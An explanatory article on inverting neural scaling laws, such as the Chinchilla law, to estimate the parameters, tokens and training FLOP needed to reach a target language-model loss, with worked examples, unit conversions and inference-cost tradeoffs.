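# Estimating the training compute needed to reach a target loss from neural scaling laws

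## Loss, training compute and scaling laws

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts a neural network's performance from the resources used to train it. For large language models, the usual formula uses the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and the amount of training text to predict the loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers fit the formula to the losses of many small models, then extrapolate to models that are too expensive to train more than once.

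The formula can also be used to calculate the model size, amount of text and number of arithmetic operations needed to reach a chosen loss. This calculation gained a practical use in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed loss as a measure that AI developers could share and build safety standards on. Twelve days later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and discussed "common limits" based on loss. If a limit is set as a loss, the amount of compute needed to reach it matters.

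### Loss, nats and perplexity

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes how to score it: look up the probability the model gave to each token that did come next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average. The result is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens,

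L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | the tokens before it)

A model that assigned probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of 0, and one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8.

Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2 the unit would be the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity carries the same information on another scale: it is e raised to the loss in nats. A small example from Jurafsky and Martin's *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, uses a language of three colours and the test text "red red red red blue":

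- Model A gives each colour a probability of 1/3. Its loss is ln 3 = 1.099 nats (1.585 bits) and its perplexity is 3.
- Model B gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Its loss is (4 × 0.223 + 2.303)/5 = 0.639 nats (0.922 bits) and its perplexity is 1.89.

Model A's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing evenly among three options, and model B's to choosing evenly among slightly fewer than two. The test text has to be held out, meaning absent from the training data, because the model may otherwise have memorised it, which would make the loss too low.

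Losses are comparable only on the same text and, as *N-gram Language Models* warns, with the same vocabulary. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, gives OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as about 0.99 nats on the company's internal source code, a perplexity of about 2.7. Code is easier to predict than web text, so this figure doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is better than a model with a loss of 2 on web pages. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the scaling runs of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) had losses below 1 nat on code from GitHub and above 2 on web text. Some authors report bits per byte instead, which removes the effect of how a tokenizer splits the text but not the effect of the text itself.

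Small differences in loss can matter. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind compared two models trained with about the same compute, Gopher and the smaller, longer-trained Chinchilla. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Gopher's perplexity was 7.75 and Chinchilla's was 7.16, a difference in loss of only 0.08 nats. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Gopher answered 60.0% of the questions correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%. The perplexity gap may slightly overstate Chinchilla's advantage, because its larger training set was more likely to contain test text.

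Loss should also have a floor above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and a loss of L nats per token corresponds to a code of about L/ln 2 bits per token. No compressor can eliminate the bits needed to encode the unpredictable part of the text.

### Where C = 6ND comes from

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is the training compute. C is a count of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOPs), unlike FLOP/s, which measures speed. The standard estimate of C comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

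Most of the work in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. In the forward pass, which computes the predictions, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes about 2N operations. The backward pass works out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. It needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass: one carries the error signal back to the layer below, and the other gives the adjustment for the layer's own parameters. So it costs about 4N. The sum is 6N per token, and over D tokens

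C ≈ 6ND

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's training compute.

The largest omission from the count is usually attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute as the context, the stretch of text the model takes in at once, gets longer. In the count by Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of the omitted compute to 2N is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token). This ratio is about 5% for a context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600. With Chinchilla's width of 8,192, the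 omitted compute would equal 2N at a context of about 98,000 tokens, so the rule needs a correction for training on very long documents.

The rule also omits the embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors, and small items such as biases and normalisation. Hoffmann and colleagues counted nearly everything the rule omits for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. An error of 10% hardly matters here, but a difference in how N is defined can matter more. Kaplan's N excludes embedding parameters, while Hoffmann's includes them. These are a sizeable share of a small model's parameters, so an N from one law should not be used in the other.

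A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N must be the number of these active parameters. The research group Epoch AI applies the rule this way in its dataset *compute vs accuracy*. For a DeepSeek model from May 2024, the calculation is 6 × 21 billion active parameters × 8.1 trillion tokens = 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Finally, 6ND covers one successful pretraining run. It excludes failed runs, the small runs used to fit the scaling law, and the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Leaving out reinforcement learning is right when estimating the compute needed to reach a pretraining loss because, as Kaplan notes, that loss does not depend on it, though reinforcement learning does add to a developer's costs.

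### The Chinchilla law

The formula most often used to connect loss with N and D is the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, known as the Chinchilla law after their model:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. Hoffmann's team interprets it as the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token, which would make it the entropy of natural text. In practice, E is whatever constant makes the curve fit best.

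The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size. Even with unlimited data and perfect training, a transformer with N parameters can represent only some of the possible predictors, and the best of them falls short of the ideal one. The term B/D^β is the loss added by finite training. The model is trained on a sample of D tokens for a limited number of steps, so it ends up somewhat worse than the best model of its size. The formula assumes that the first term depends only on N and the second only on D, and that training uses each token roughly once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) alter or extend the formula for cases where data run short and training has to repeat them.

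Each of the two shrinking terms is a power law. Multiplying N by ten always divides A/N^α by the same factor, 10^α. Taking logarithms gives ln(A/N^α) = ln A − α ln N, which is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. Adding the constant E makes the line curve. If D is so large that its term vanishes, the slope of ln L against ln N is −α(L − E)/L, which flattens towards zero as the loss nears the floor. The table illustrates this with values calculated from the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), assuming unlimited data.

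| Parameters N | Loss above the floor | Whole loss | Fall in whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 2.044 | |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 1.852 | 9.4% |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 1.764 | 4.7% |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 1.724 | 2.3% |

The second column shrinks by a factor of 2.19 at every step and would plot as a straight line, while the third would plot as a curve that levels off. Nobody can measure the floor E directly, and subtracting the wrong value turns the line into a curve, so E has to be fitted together with the other constants.

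*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found that as the training set grew, the error of a translation model of fixed size followed a power law plus a constant, which set a floor on the error. Kaplan's 2020 laws had no floor, though the paper acknowledged that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

### Fitting the constants

Researchers fit scaling laws to a scaling ladder, a set of training runs that vary in model size and training length but share the same architecture, data, tokenizer, optimizer and settings. Hoffmann's ladder had more than 400 runs, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and from 5 to 500 billion tokens. Each run provides a parameter count N, a number of training tokens D and a final loss.

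The loss should be the final one, because training normally lowers the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, on a schedule that lasts the whole run. Halfway through a long run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% too long clearly hurts the result. They attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan, who had favoured larger models and less data, to the use of such mid-run losses.

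They used the ladder in three ways:

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths, noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute, and fitted power laws to the sizes and token counts of those winners.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and located the best size at the bottom of a parabola fitted to the losses.
3. They fitted the five-constant formula above to the final losses of all these runs together.

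The first two approaches show how to divide a compute budget between parameters (N) and tokens (D). The third also gives a loss for any pair of N and D, which is needed to estimate the compute required to reach a target loss.

To fit the formula, researchers compare the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, so that a 1% miss counts the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2. The penalty on each difference r between the logarithms is the Huber error, which is r²/2 when |r| is below a threshold δ and δ(|r| − δ/2) above it. Because this penalty grows only linearly for large misses, a few bad runs distort the curve less than they would with squared error. Hoffmann's team set δ to 0.001, or roughly a tenth of a percent of the loss. They report that with larger values, the fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted the larger, held-out ones poorly.

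An optimizer called L-BFGS then adjusts the five constants step by step to reduce the total penalty. It can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the constants helps, even though a better set exists elsewhere. The remedy is to run it from many starting points and keep the best result. Hoffmann's grid has five starting values each for α, β and the logarithm of E, and six each for the logarithms of A and B, for a total of 4,500 starting points.

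This is still the usual procedure. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* keeps the same threshold and uses 324 starts, while *Practical Scaling Laws* draws its starts at random. None of these numbers has a deep justification. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how far scaling-law estimates can be trusted, calls the range and spacing of Hoffmann's grid "entirely heuristic".

### The forward and the inverse question

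Hoffmann's team studied how to choose N and D to minimize the loss for a given compute budget C. Developers often face this forward problem because they know how many chips they will have and for how long, which fixes C. The inverse problem is to find the least compute needed to reach a given loss, which Kaplan and colleagues had already named C_min.

Under a fixed law, both questions use the same curve, but they differ greatly in how sensitive their answers are to errors. In the table above, going from 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters lowers the loss by 0.04 nats. A tenfold error in the size of such a model would therefore shift its predicted loss by only 0.04 nats, while an error of 0.04 nats in the law would shift the size estimated from a given loss by a factor of ten.

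Hardware planners were interested in estimating the compute needed to reach a target loss even before language models became large. Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu wanted predictable learning curves to estimate how much data and compute a gain in accuracy would require, and to guide the design of computing systems. Laboratories face the same question when they choose a target for their next model, and would face it again under limits of the kind Pachocki proposed.

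Forecasters outside the labs usually know models' losses but not their training compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses OpenAI published for 13 models. They found that loss on the company's code fell by about 0.022 nats a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 nats a year since. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without those figures, an outsider who wants to know how much of the fall came from more compute has to estimate how much compute each loss would have required under an unchanged training recipe.

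## Solving a scaling law for model size, data and compute

Calculating the compute needed to reach a target loss takes only algebra. The one choice is how much of the reduction in loss should come from a larger model and how much from more data. A fixed model size or a limited supply of text removes that choice and can make the target unreachable.

### A law with compute as its only variable

The simplest scaling law has one input:

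L = E + a/C^g

E is the floor, and a and g are fitted constants. The difference L − E is the reducible loss, written r from here on. Since r = a/C^g, the compute needed for a target is

C = (a/r)^(1/g)

No amount of compute reaches a target loss at or below the floor, and C grows without limit as r approaches zero. The constant a cancels in the ratio of compute for two targets, C₂/C₁ = (r₁/r₂)^(1/g). In the example below, g is about 0.178 and 1/g is about 5.6, so halving r requires about 49 times as much compute.

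*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits laws of this form. It first estimates the best training length for each model size by finding the lowest loss, averaged over five random seeds, at each level of compute. It then fits the curve to runs of that length. The curve therefore describes only runs that divide their compute well between model size and training tokens. It gives the total compute needed to reach a target loss, but not the model size or the number of tokens.

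### Dividing the reducible loss between model and data

Under the Chinchilla law, the reducible loss has two parts:

r = A/N^α + B/D^β

Many pairs of N and D satisfy this equation for the same r, at different costs. To find the cheapest pair, let s be the share of r left to the model term, so that A/N^α = sr and B/D^β = (1 − s)r. Each equation now has one unknown:

N = (A/(sr))^(1/α)

D = (B/((1 − s)r))^(1/β)

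The compute is 6ND. Its logarithm is

ln C = constant − (1/α) ln s − (1/β) ln(1 − s)

where the constant covers everything that does not depend on s. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives 1/(αs) = 1/(β(1 − s)), and hence

s = β/(α + β)

This is the minimum, because it is the only stationary point and C goes to infinity as s approaches 0 or 1. The best split depends only on the two exponents, not on A, B or the target. If α is the smaller exponent, the model term shrinks more slowly with N than the data term does with D, so compute is lowest when the model term makes up more than half of r.

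The same condition is equivalent to α × (model term) = β × (data term). Raising N by 1% adds as much compute as raising D by 1%, so at the point that minimizes compute, both must lower the loss equally. *Skaling* (2026) uses this balance to find the best ratio of tokens to parameters in a set of training runs called Farseer, without assuming a formula for the loss.

Substituting the best s gives the closed forms:

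N = (A(α + β)/(βr))^(1/α)

D = (B(α + β)/(αr))^(1/β)

C = 6 × (A(α + β)/β)^(1/α) × (B(α + β)/α)^(1/β) × r^−(1/α + 1/β)

The last line has the same form as the one-variable law, with 1/g = 1/α + 1/β, or g = αβ/(α + β). *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) derives the same exponent for a law that predicts benchmark pass rates instead of loss. Because g is smaller than either α or β, loss falls more slowly with compute than with model size or data alone, as extra compute has to cover increases in both.

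*Skaling* raises the sum of the two terms to a power k, so that L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k. The outer power changes the loss but not the allocation that minimizes it for a given budget. Replacing r with r^(1/k) in the formulas above inverts this law.

### Agreement with Hoffmann's allocation formulas

Hoffmann and colleagues solved the forward problem, minimizing the loss for a fixed C. Their answer is

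N_opt = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

Minimizing loss for a fixed compute budget and minimizing compute for a target loss should have the same solutions. If another pair (N, D) reached the same loss with less compute, using the saved compute to add parameters would lower the loss further, so the original pair would not have been the best for its budget. The algebra confirms this. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the balance condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β gives N^(α+β) = (αA/(βB)) × (C/6)^β, and taking the (α+β)th root gives Hoffmann's N_opt, including the exponent 1/(α+β) in G.

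The exponent in G is worth checking when copying these formulas, because it has been misprinted before. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), which uses the Chinchilla law to forecast the compute needed for advanced AI, cites Hoffmann's formulas but prints G as αA/(βB), without the exponent. With the published constants, this gives G = 1.20 instead of 1.34. The resulting model would be about 11% too small, which would raise the reducible loss by less than 0.1%. With the refitted constants used below, the same error would make the model 84% too large.

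Hoffmann's own appendix has a misprint too. Its table of optimal models for the parametric law lists 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 175 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, but 6ND is 1.26 × 10²⁵.

The formulas also give the best number of tokens per parameter, D/N = C/(6N²). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio varies with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it stays constant only if α and β are equal. The ratio is then (B/A)^(1/α), and the popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A when α is about 0.35.

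### A target of 1.9, worked through

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law to data reconstructed from one of Hoffmann's charts. This example uses its constants, which are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The target loss is 1.9 nats per token.

1. The reducible loss is r = 1.9 − 1.8172 = 0.0828.
2. The model's share is s = 0.3658/(0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.5126. That leaves 0.04244 for the model term and 0.04036 for the data term.
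3. The model size is N = (482.01/0.04244)^(1/0.3478), or about 11,356 to the power 2.875. This is 4.57 × 10¹¹, or 457 billion parameters.
4. The data requirement is D = (2085.43/0.04036)^(1/0.3658), or about 51,676 to the power 2.734. This is 7.67 × 10¹², or 7.7 trillion tokens.
5. The compute is C = 6ND = 2.10 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

As a check, Hoffmann's formula with G = 0.1196 and this C gives the same N. The equivalent law in terms of compute alone is roughly L = 1.8172 + 2,709/C^0.1783.

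For comparison, the same constants predict a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla. Lowering that by 0.074 nats takes about 36 times Chinchilla's compute. The best ratio hardly changes over this range, going from 18.4 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute to 16.8 at the target. (The extra digits are only there so that readers can follow the arithmetic. The constants are much less certain than that.)

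### How much the split matters

The table shows what happens if s is not the best share. The target is still 1.9.

| Share of r left to the model term | Parameters N | Tokens D | Compute C (FLOP) | C relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.60 × 10¹² | 2.36 × 10¹² | 5.10 × 10²⁵ | 2.43 |
| 0.50 | 4.91 × 10¹¹ | 7.15 × 10¹² | 2.11 × 10²⁵ | 1.002 |
| 0.513 (best) | 4.57 × 10¹¹ | 7.67 × 10¹² | 2.10 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
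| 0.75 | 1.53 × 10¹¹ | 4.76 × 10¹³ | 4.37 × 10²⁵ | 2.08 |

Splitting r equally between the two terms takes only 0.2% more compute than the best split here, and 3% more with the published constants, whose exponents are further apart. For a quick estimate, one can therefore skip the optimization and use N = (2A/r)^(1/α) and D = (2B/r)^(1/β). Even putting three quarters of r in one term only about doubles the compute. Compute is far more sensitive to the size of r. Reducing r by a tenth, or 0.008 nats, raises the compute by about 80%.

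A related question is how much loss a developer gives up by choosing the wrong model size for a fixed budget. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* has an exact answer. If the model is m times the best size for its budget, and has 1/m times the best number of tokens, the reducible loss is larger by the factor

Φ = (β/(α + β)) × m^−α + (α/(α + β)) × m^β

Near m = 1 this is approximately 1 + (αβ/2)(ln m)². The penalty grows with the square of the error, so small errors in model size raise the loss very little. In the example, a model twice the best size has a reducible loss 3.1% above the minimum, a difference of 0.0026 nats. Making up for that would take about 19% more compute.

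Large departures from the optimal model size substantially increase the compute needed, as GPT-3 illustrates. OpenAI trained this 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. An anonymous worksheet on the graphing site Desmos calculates a loss of 2.0025 from the model's size and compute (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP), using the law with its published constants. The closed forms give the same loss for 15 billion parameters, 1.17 trillion tokens and 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. Under this law, GPT-3 used three times the compute it needed and was almost twelve times too large for its loss.

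Some researchers fix the ratio of tokens to parameters instead of optimizing it. *Ambiguous Fits*, for example, makes its long-range predictions along the line D = 20N. Substituting this into the law leaves an equation in N alone. The equation generally has no closed-form solution, because N appears with two different exponents, but it can be solved quickly by numerical methods. For the target of 1.9, the result is 419 billion parameters, 8.4 trillion tokens and 2.11 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 0.3% above the minimum compute. The gap widens slowly over many orders of magnitude. With a fixed ratio, the term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates, and the compute exponent falls from αβ/(α + β) to half the smaller of α and β, which here is a drop from 0.178 to 0.174.

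### When the model size is fixed

A developer may need a model that fits on a particular chip or answers quickly enough. N is then given, and the law has only one unknown left:

D = (B/(r − A/N^α))^(1/β)

A model with N parameters can reach the target loss only if A/N^α is smaller than the reducible loss r. Otherwise the model term alone is at least as large as r, and no amount of data is enough. N must therefore exceed (A/r)^(1/α), which is s^(1/α) times the optimal size. For a target loss of 1.9, this limit is 14.6% of the optimal 457 billion parameters, or 67 billion.

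A model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion parameters, is just above the limit. Its model term is 0.0815, which leaves 0.0013 for the data term. Under the formula, training it to the target loss would take 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP and about 9 × 10¹⁶ tokens, some 12,000 times as many tokens as for the optimal model. A model with 60 billion parameters could not reach the target with any amount of data, because its loss would level off at 1.903.

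The cost of choosing a smaller model stays moderate until its size gets near the limit. If N is k times the optimal size for the target, the number of tokens has to change by the factor

D/D_opt = ((1 − s)/(1 − s × k^−α))^(1/β)

and the compute by k times that factor. The target does not appear in the expression, so one table serves for every loss. de Vries, in *Go smol or go home*, pointed this out and calculated the trade-off from the published law with slightly adjusted exponents. The table sets those results beside values calculated from the refitted constants.

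| Model size relative to the optimum | Tokens relative to the optimum | Compute relative to the minimum | Compute according to de Vries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 2.87 | |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.15 | |
| 0.75 | 1.38 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 8.7 | 2.6 | about 2 |
| 0.25 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 2.88 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 14.1 | |

A blog post on Educating Silicon makes the same calculation for the refitted law. Its figures are slightly higher, such as 15.4 instead of 14.1 in the last row, and match the results of using exponents rounded to 0.35 and 0.37.

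The post then applies its table to Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta trained on about 200 tokens per parameter, or ten times the usual ratio. It concludes that the model took about three times the minimum compute and should perform like an optimal model of 260 billion parameters. This seems to be a misreading, because the post looks up the factor of ten in the column for total tokens, not tokens per parameter. Putting 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens directly into the law gives an optimal equivalent of 186 billion parameters and a compute overhead of 72%. (Llama 3 had a different recipe from Chinchilla, so even the corrected figures only illustrate the method.)

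De Vries also proposed a "critical model size" of about 30% of the optimum, below which further shrinking brings little benefit for the extra compute it requires. This threshold is a judgement about where the curve gets steep. The mathematical limit is lower, at about 10% of the optimum with the constants de Vries used.

It is harder to establish whether real models have such a limit. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest of them on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, and they found no evidence of a critical size. But the Chinchilla law also predicts that loss keeps falling, more and more slowly, towards a floor set by model size, so the experiment does not rule out a limit. They also found that laws fitted only to ordinary runs, with up to 100 tokens per parameter, overestimate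 the benefit of additional data in very long runs. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example would need more than a million tokens per parameter, far more than they tested. If the overestimate extends that far, even 9 × 10¹⁶ tokens would be too few to reach the target loss.

### When the data are limited

The case of limited data mirrors that of a fixed model. If the closed form asks for more tokens than the developer has, D is set to the available amount and the model has to make up the difference:

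N = (A/(r − B/D^β))^(1/α)

The lower limit on data is now D = (B/r)^(1/β), or (1 − s)^(1/β) times the optimal number of tokens. With the refitted constants, this limit is 14% of the optimal number, so a larger model can cut the data requirement by at most a factor of about seven. A target loss of 1.9 requires at least 1.08 trillion tokens. A developer with 2 trillion tokens would need a model of 6.6 trillion parameters and 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the minimum compute. With 1 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would only reach a loss of 1.902.

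When N and D both have upper limits, the target is possible if and only if the law predicts a loss at or below it for the largest allowed N and D.

These formulas assume that the model sees each token once and that extra parameters never raise the loss. *Practical Scaling Laws* disputes the second assumption, because a very large model can memorize a small dataset and then do worse on new text. The paper therefore requires that, for a finite amount of data and training, the loss of an infinitely large model should return to the level of a model whose training has collapsed. The Chinchilla law doesn't meet this requirement, since its loss falls to E + B/D^β in that limit. If the paper is right, the answer for limited data underestimates the loss of very large models, and the 6.6-trillion-parameter model above might miss its target.

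The same paper separates the number of distinct tokens, D, from the number of tokens processed during training, T. Repeating the data raises T and the compute while D stays fixed. A developer short of text can also lower the loss this way, but 6ND no longer measures the compute.

### Adding the cost of using the model

Minimizing 6ND for a given loss minimizes the cost of training a model but ignores the cost of running it for users. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* reports that from 2020 to March 2023, developers chose model sizes to minimize training compute for a given capability. Demand for AI products then grew so much that running the models became a large or dominant part of the cost. This made it cheaper overall to train smaller models on more data, and training compute could grow without an increase in model size, as it did between Llama 2 70B and Llama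 3 70B.

Sardana and colleagues add this cost to the inverse problem. Running a model, known as inference, takes only a forward pass, at about 2N operations per token. If I is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime, the task is to minimize

6ND + 2NI

while keeping the loss at the target. This requires an estimate of I before training starts. Sardana and colleagues also assume that demand depends only on the model's loss and not on its size, although they note that a smaller model may attract more use because it responds faster.

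The balance between the two terms of the law now becomes

αA/N^α = βB/D^β × (1 + I/(3D))

The factor in brackets arises because a larger N now raises the cost of inference as well as that of training. It leaves more of r to the model term, which means a smaller model and more data. Substituting this condition into the law eliminates N:

r = (B/D^β) × (1 + β/α) + (βBI/(3α))/D^(β+1)

When I is zero, the last term vanishes and the equation gives the earlier closed form for D. Otherwise D appears with two powers, β and β + 1. Sardana and colleagues prove that such an equation has no general closed-form solution, apart from a few special values of β that turn it into a simple polynomial. They solve it with Newton's method, which starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it by following the curve's tangent line to zero. The right-hand side always falls as D rises, so there is exactly one solution,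 which trial and error will also find. Substituting D into the scaling law then gives N.

For the target of 1.9 and a lifetime use of 100 trillion tokens, the refitted constants give:

| | Cheapest to train | Cheapest overall |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 457 billion | 189 billion |
| Training tokens | 7.7 trillion | 28 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Inference compute | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
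| Total | 1.12 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |

Training costs 52% more, but the total falls by 38%.

The effect depends on how inference demand compares with the amount of training data. Sardana and colleagues, using close to the published constants, consider a developer who wants the loss of an optimal 7-billion-parameter model and expects 100 billion tokens of use. The best choice is then a 6-billion-parameter model with 18% more data, a small adjustment. For the loss of an optimal 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, it is a model of 13.6 billion parameters with 2.84 times the data, which saves 28% of the total compute. (Their table of further examples lists one model at 6.33 million parameters. The operation count beside it fits 633 million.)

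Counting operations understates the advantage of small models, because chips are often much less efficient when generating text than during training. Sardana and colleagues assume that training uses 50% of a chip's capacity and generation 1%, and they weight each kind of operation by its price. In one example, a 70-billion-parameter model reaches its loss with the least possible training compute and then processes 2 trillion tokens in use. Over training and use together, it needs only 1.3% more operations than the model that reaches the same loss with the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest model that does so.

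A developer who expects heavy use will therefore use more training compute than the minimum needed to reach the target loss. Anyone who applies the closed form for C to such a model's loss will underestimate its training compute. In the example above, the estimate would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer would have used 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

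## Choosing the target loss

The required compute depends steeply on the distance between the target and the irreducible loss, so an error of a few hundredths of a nat in the target can change the estimate severalfold. Errors of this size arise easily when the target comes from a loss measured on different text, with a different tokenizer or in different units.

### Converting between units

A loss per token depends on how long the tokens are, because a tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the model fewer but harder predictions. Converting the loss to bits and dividing by the average length of a token removes this effect:

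bits per character = L / (ln 2 × characters per token)

where L is the loss in nats per token. Bits per byte works the same way, and for plain English it is almost the same number, since nearly every character takes up one byte.

For example, a loss of 1.94 nats per token is 2.80 bits per token (1.94 divided by ln 2, or 0.693). If the text averages four characters per token, that is 0.70 bits per character.

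The common rule of thumb of four characters per token for English is too rough for this purpose. The table converts a target of 0.70 bits per character back into nats per token and inverts the Chinchilla law with the refitted constants.

| Characters per token | Target in nats per token | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 1.795 | unreachable, below the floor |
| 3.8 | 1.844 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 4.0 | 1.941 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
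| 4.2 | 2.038 | 8.6 × 10²² |
| 4.5 | 2.183 | 5.0 × 10²¹ |

Assuming 4.2 characters per token when the true figure is 4.0 makes the estimate 26 times too low. Counting the tokens in the test text with the tokenizer used to fit the scaling law avoids this error. Omitting the factor ln 2 when converting bits to nats raises the target to 2.8 nats per token and lowers the compute estimate to 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the figure in the row for 4.0.

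The same problem can arise within one developer's series of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's published loss curve may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. If the new tokens were 5% longer, the loss of a model that predicted the text equally well would rise from 0.91 to 0.96 nats per token. That increase is more than half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same chart.

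No conversion can correct for a difference in the text itself. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, puts an unnamed OpenAI model at about 0.76 nats on the company's code. That is far below the Chinchilla law's floor, so inverting the law would imply that no amount of compute could reach a loss that OpenAI has already reached.

A training corpus that happens to resemble the test text can lower the loss without making the model more capable. For this reason, when Patel and Han (2026) compared training corpora from different years in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they scored their models on ten benchmarks instead of using loss on a fixed dataset, and accepted noisier results.

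### A projection from 2019

The most detailed early attempt to work backwards from a target came from Baidu. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, collected accuracy targets for five tasks, partly from experts and partly from earlier estimates of the lowest possible error. They then solved learning curves from Hestness's 2017 work for the amount of data each target would take. The curves had the form

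ε = α m^β_g

where ε is the error or loss, m is the number of training samples, and β_g is a negative exponent. Solving for m gives m = (ε/α)^(1/β_g). The constant α cancels when one asks only how much the dataset must grow:

m₂/m₁ = (ε₁/ε₂)^(1/|β_g|)

A second power law, p = σ m^β_p, gives the number of parameters needed to fit that much data.

For models that predict whole words, the best loss at the time was 3.37 nats per word, from 768 million words of training text. Reaching the target of 2.48 required reducing the loss by a factor of 1.36. Loss scaled with the amount of data to the power −0.066, so this reduction takes 1.36^(1/0.066), or about 100 times as much data. The required model size scaled with the amount of data to the power 0.68, so the model would need to be 100^0.68, or about 23, times larger.

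| Task | Best result then | Target | β_g | Growth in data | Growth in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | −0.066 | 100× | 23× |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | −0.092 | 971× | 456× |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces wrong | 12% | −0.128 | 750× | 90× |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters wrong | 4% | −0.291 | 33× | 6.6× |
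| Image classification | 19.4% of images wrong | 5% | −0.309 | 81× | 12× |

The exponent matters more than the size of the improvement. Image classification needed less additional data than word prediction, even though its error had to fall almost fourfold and word prediction's by only about a quarter.

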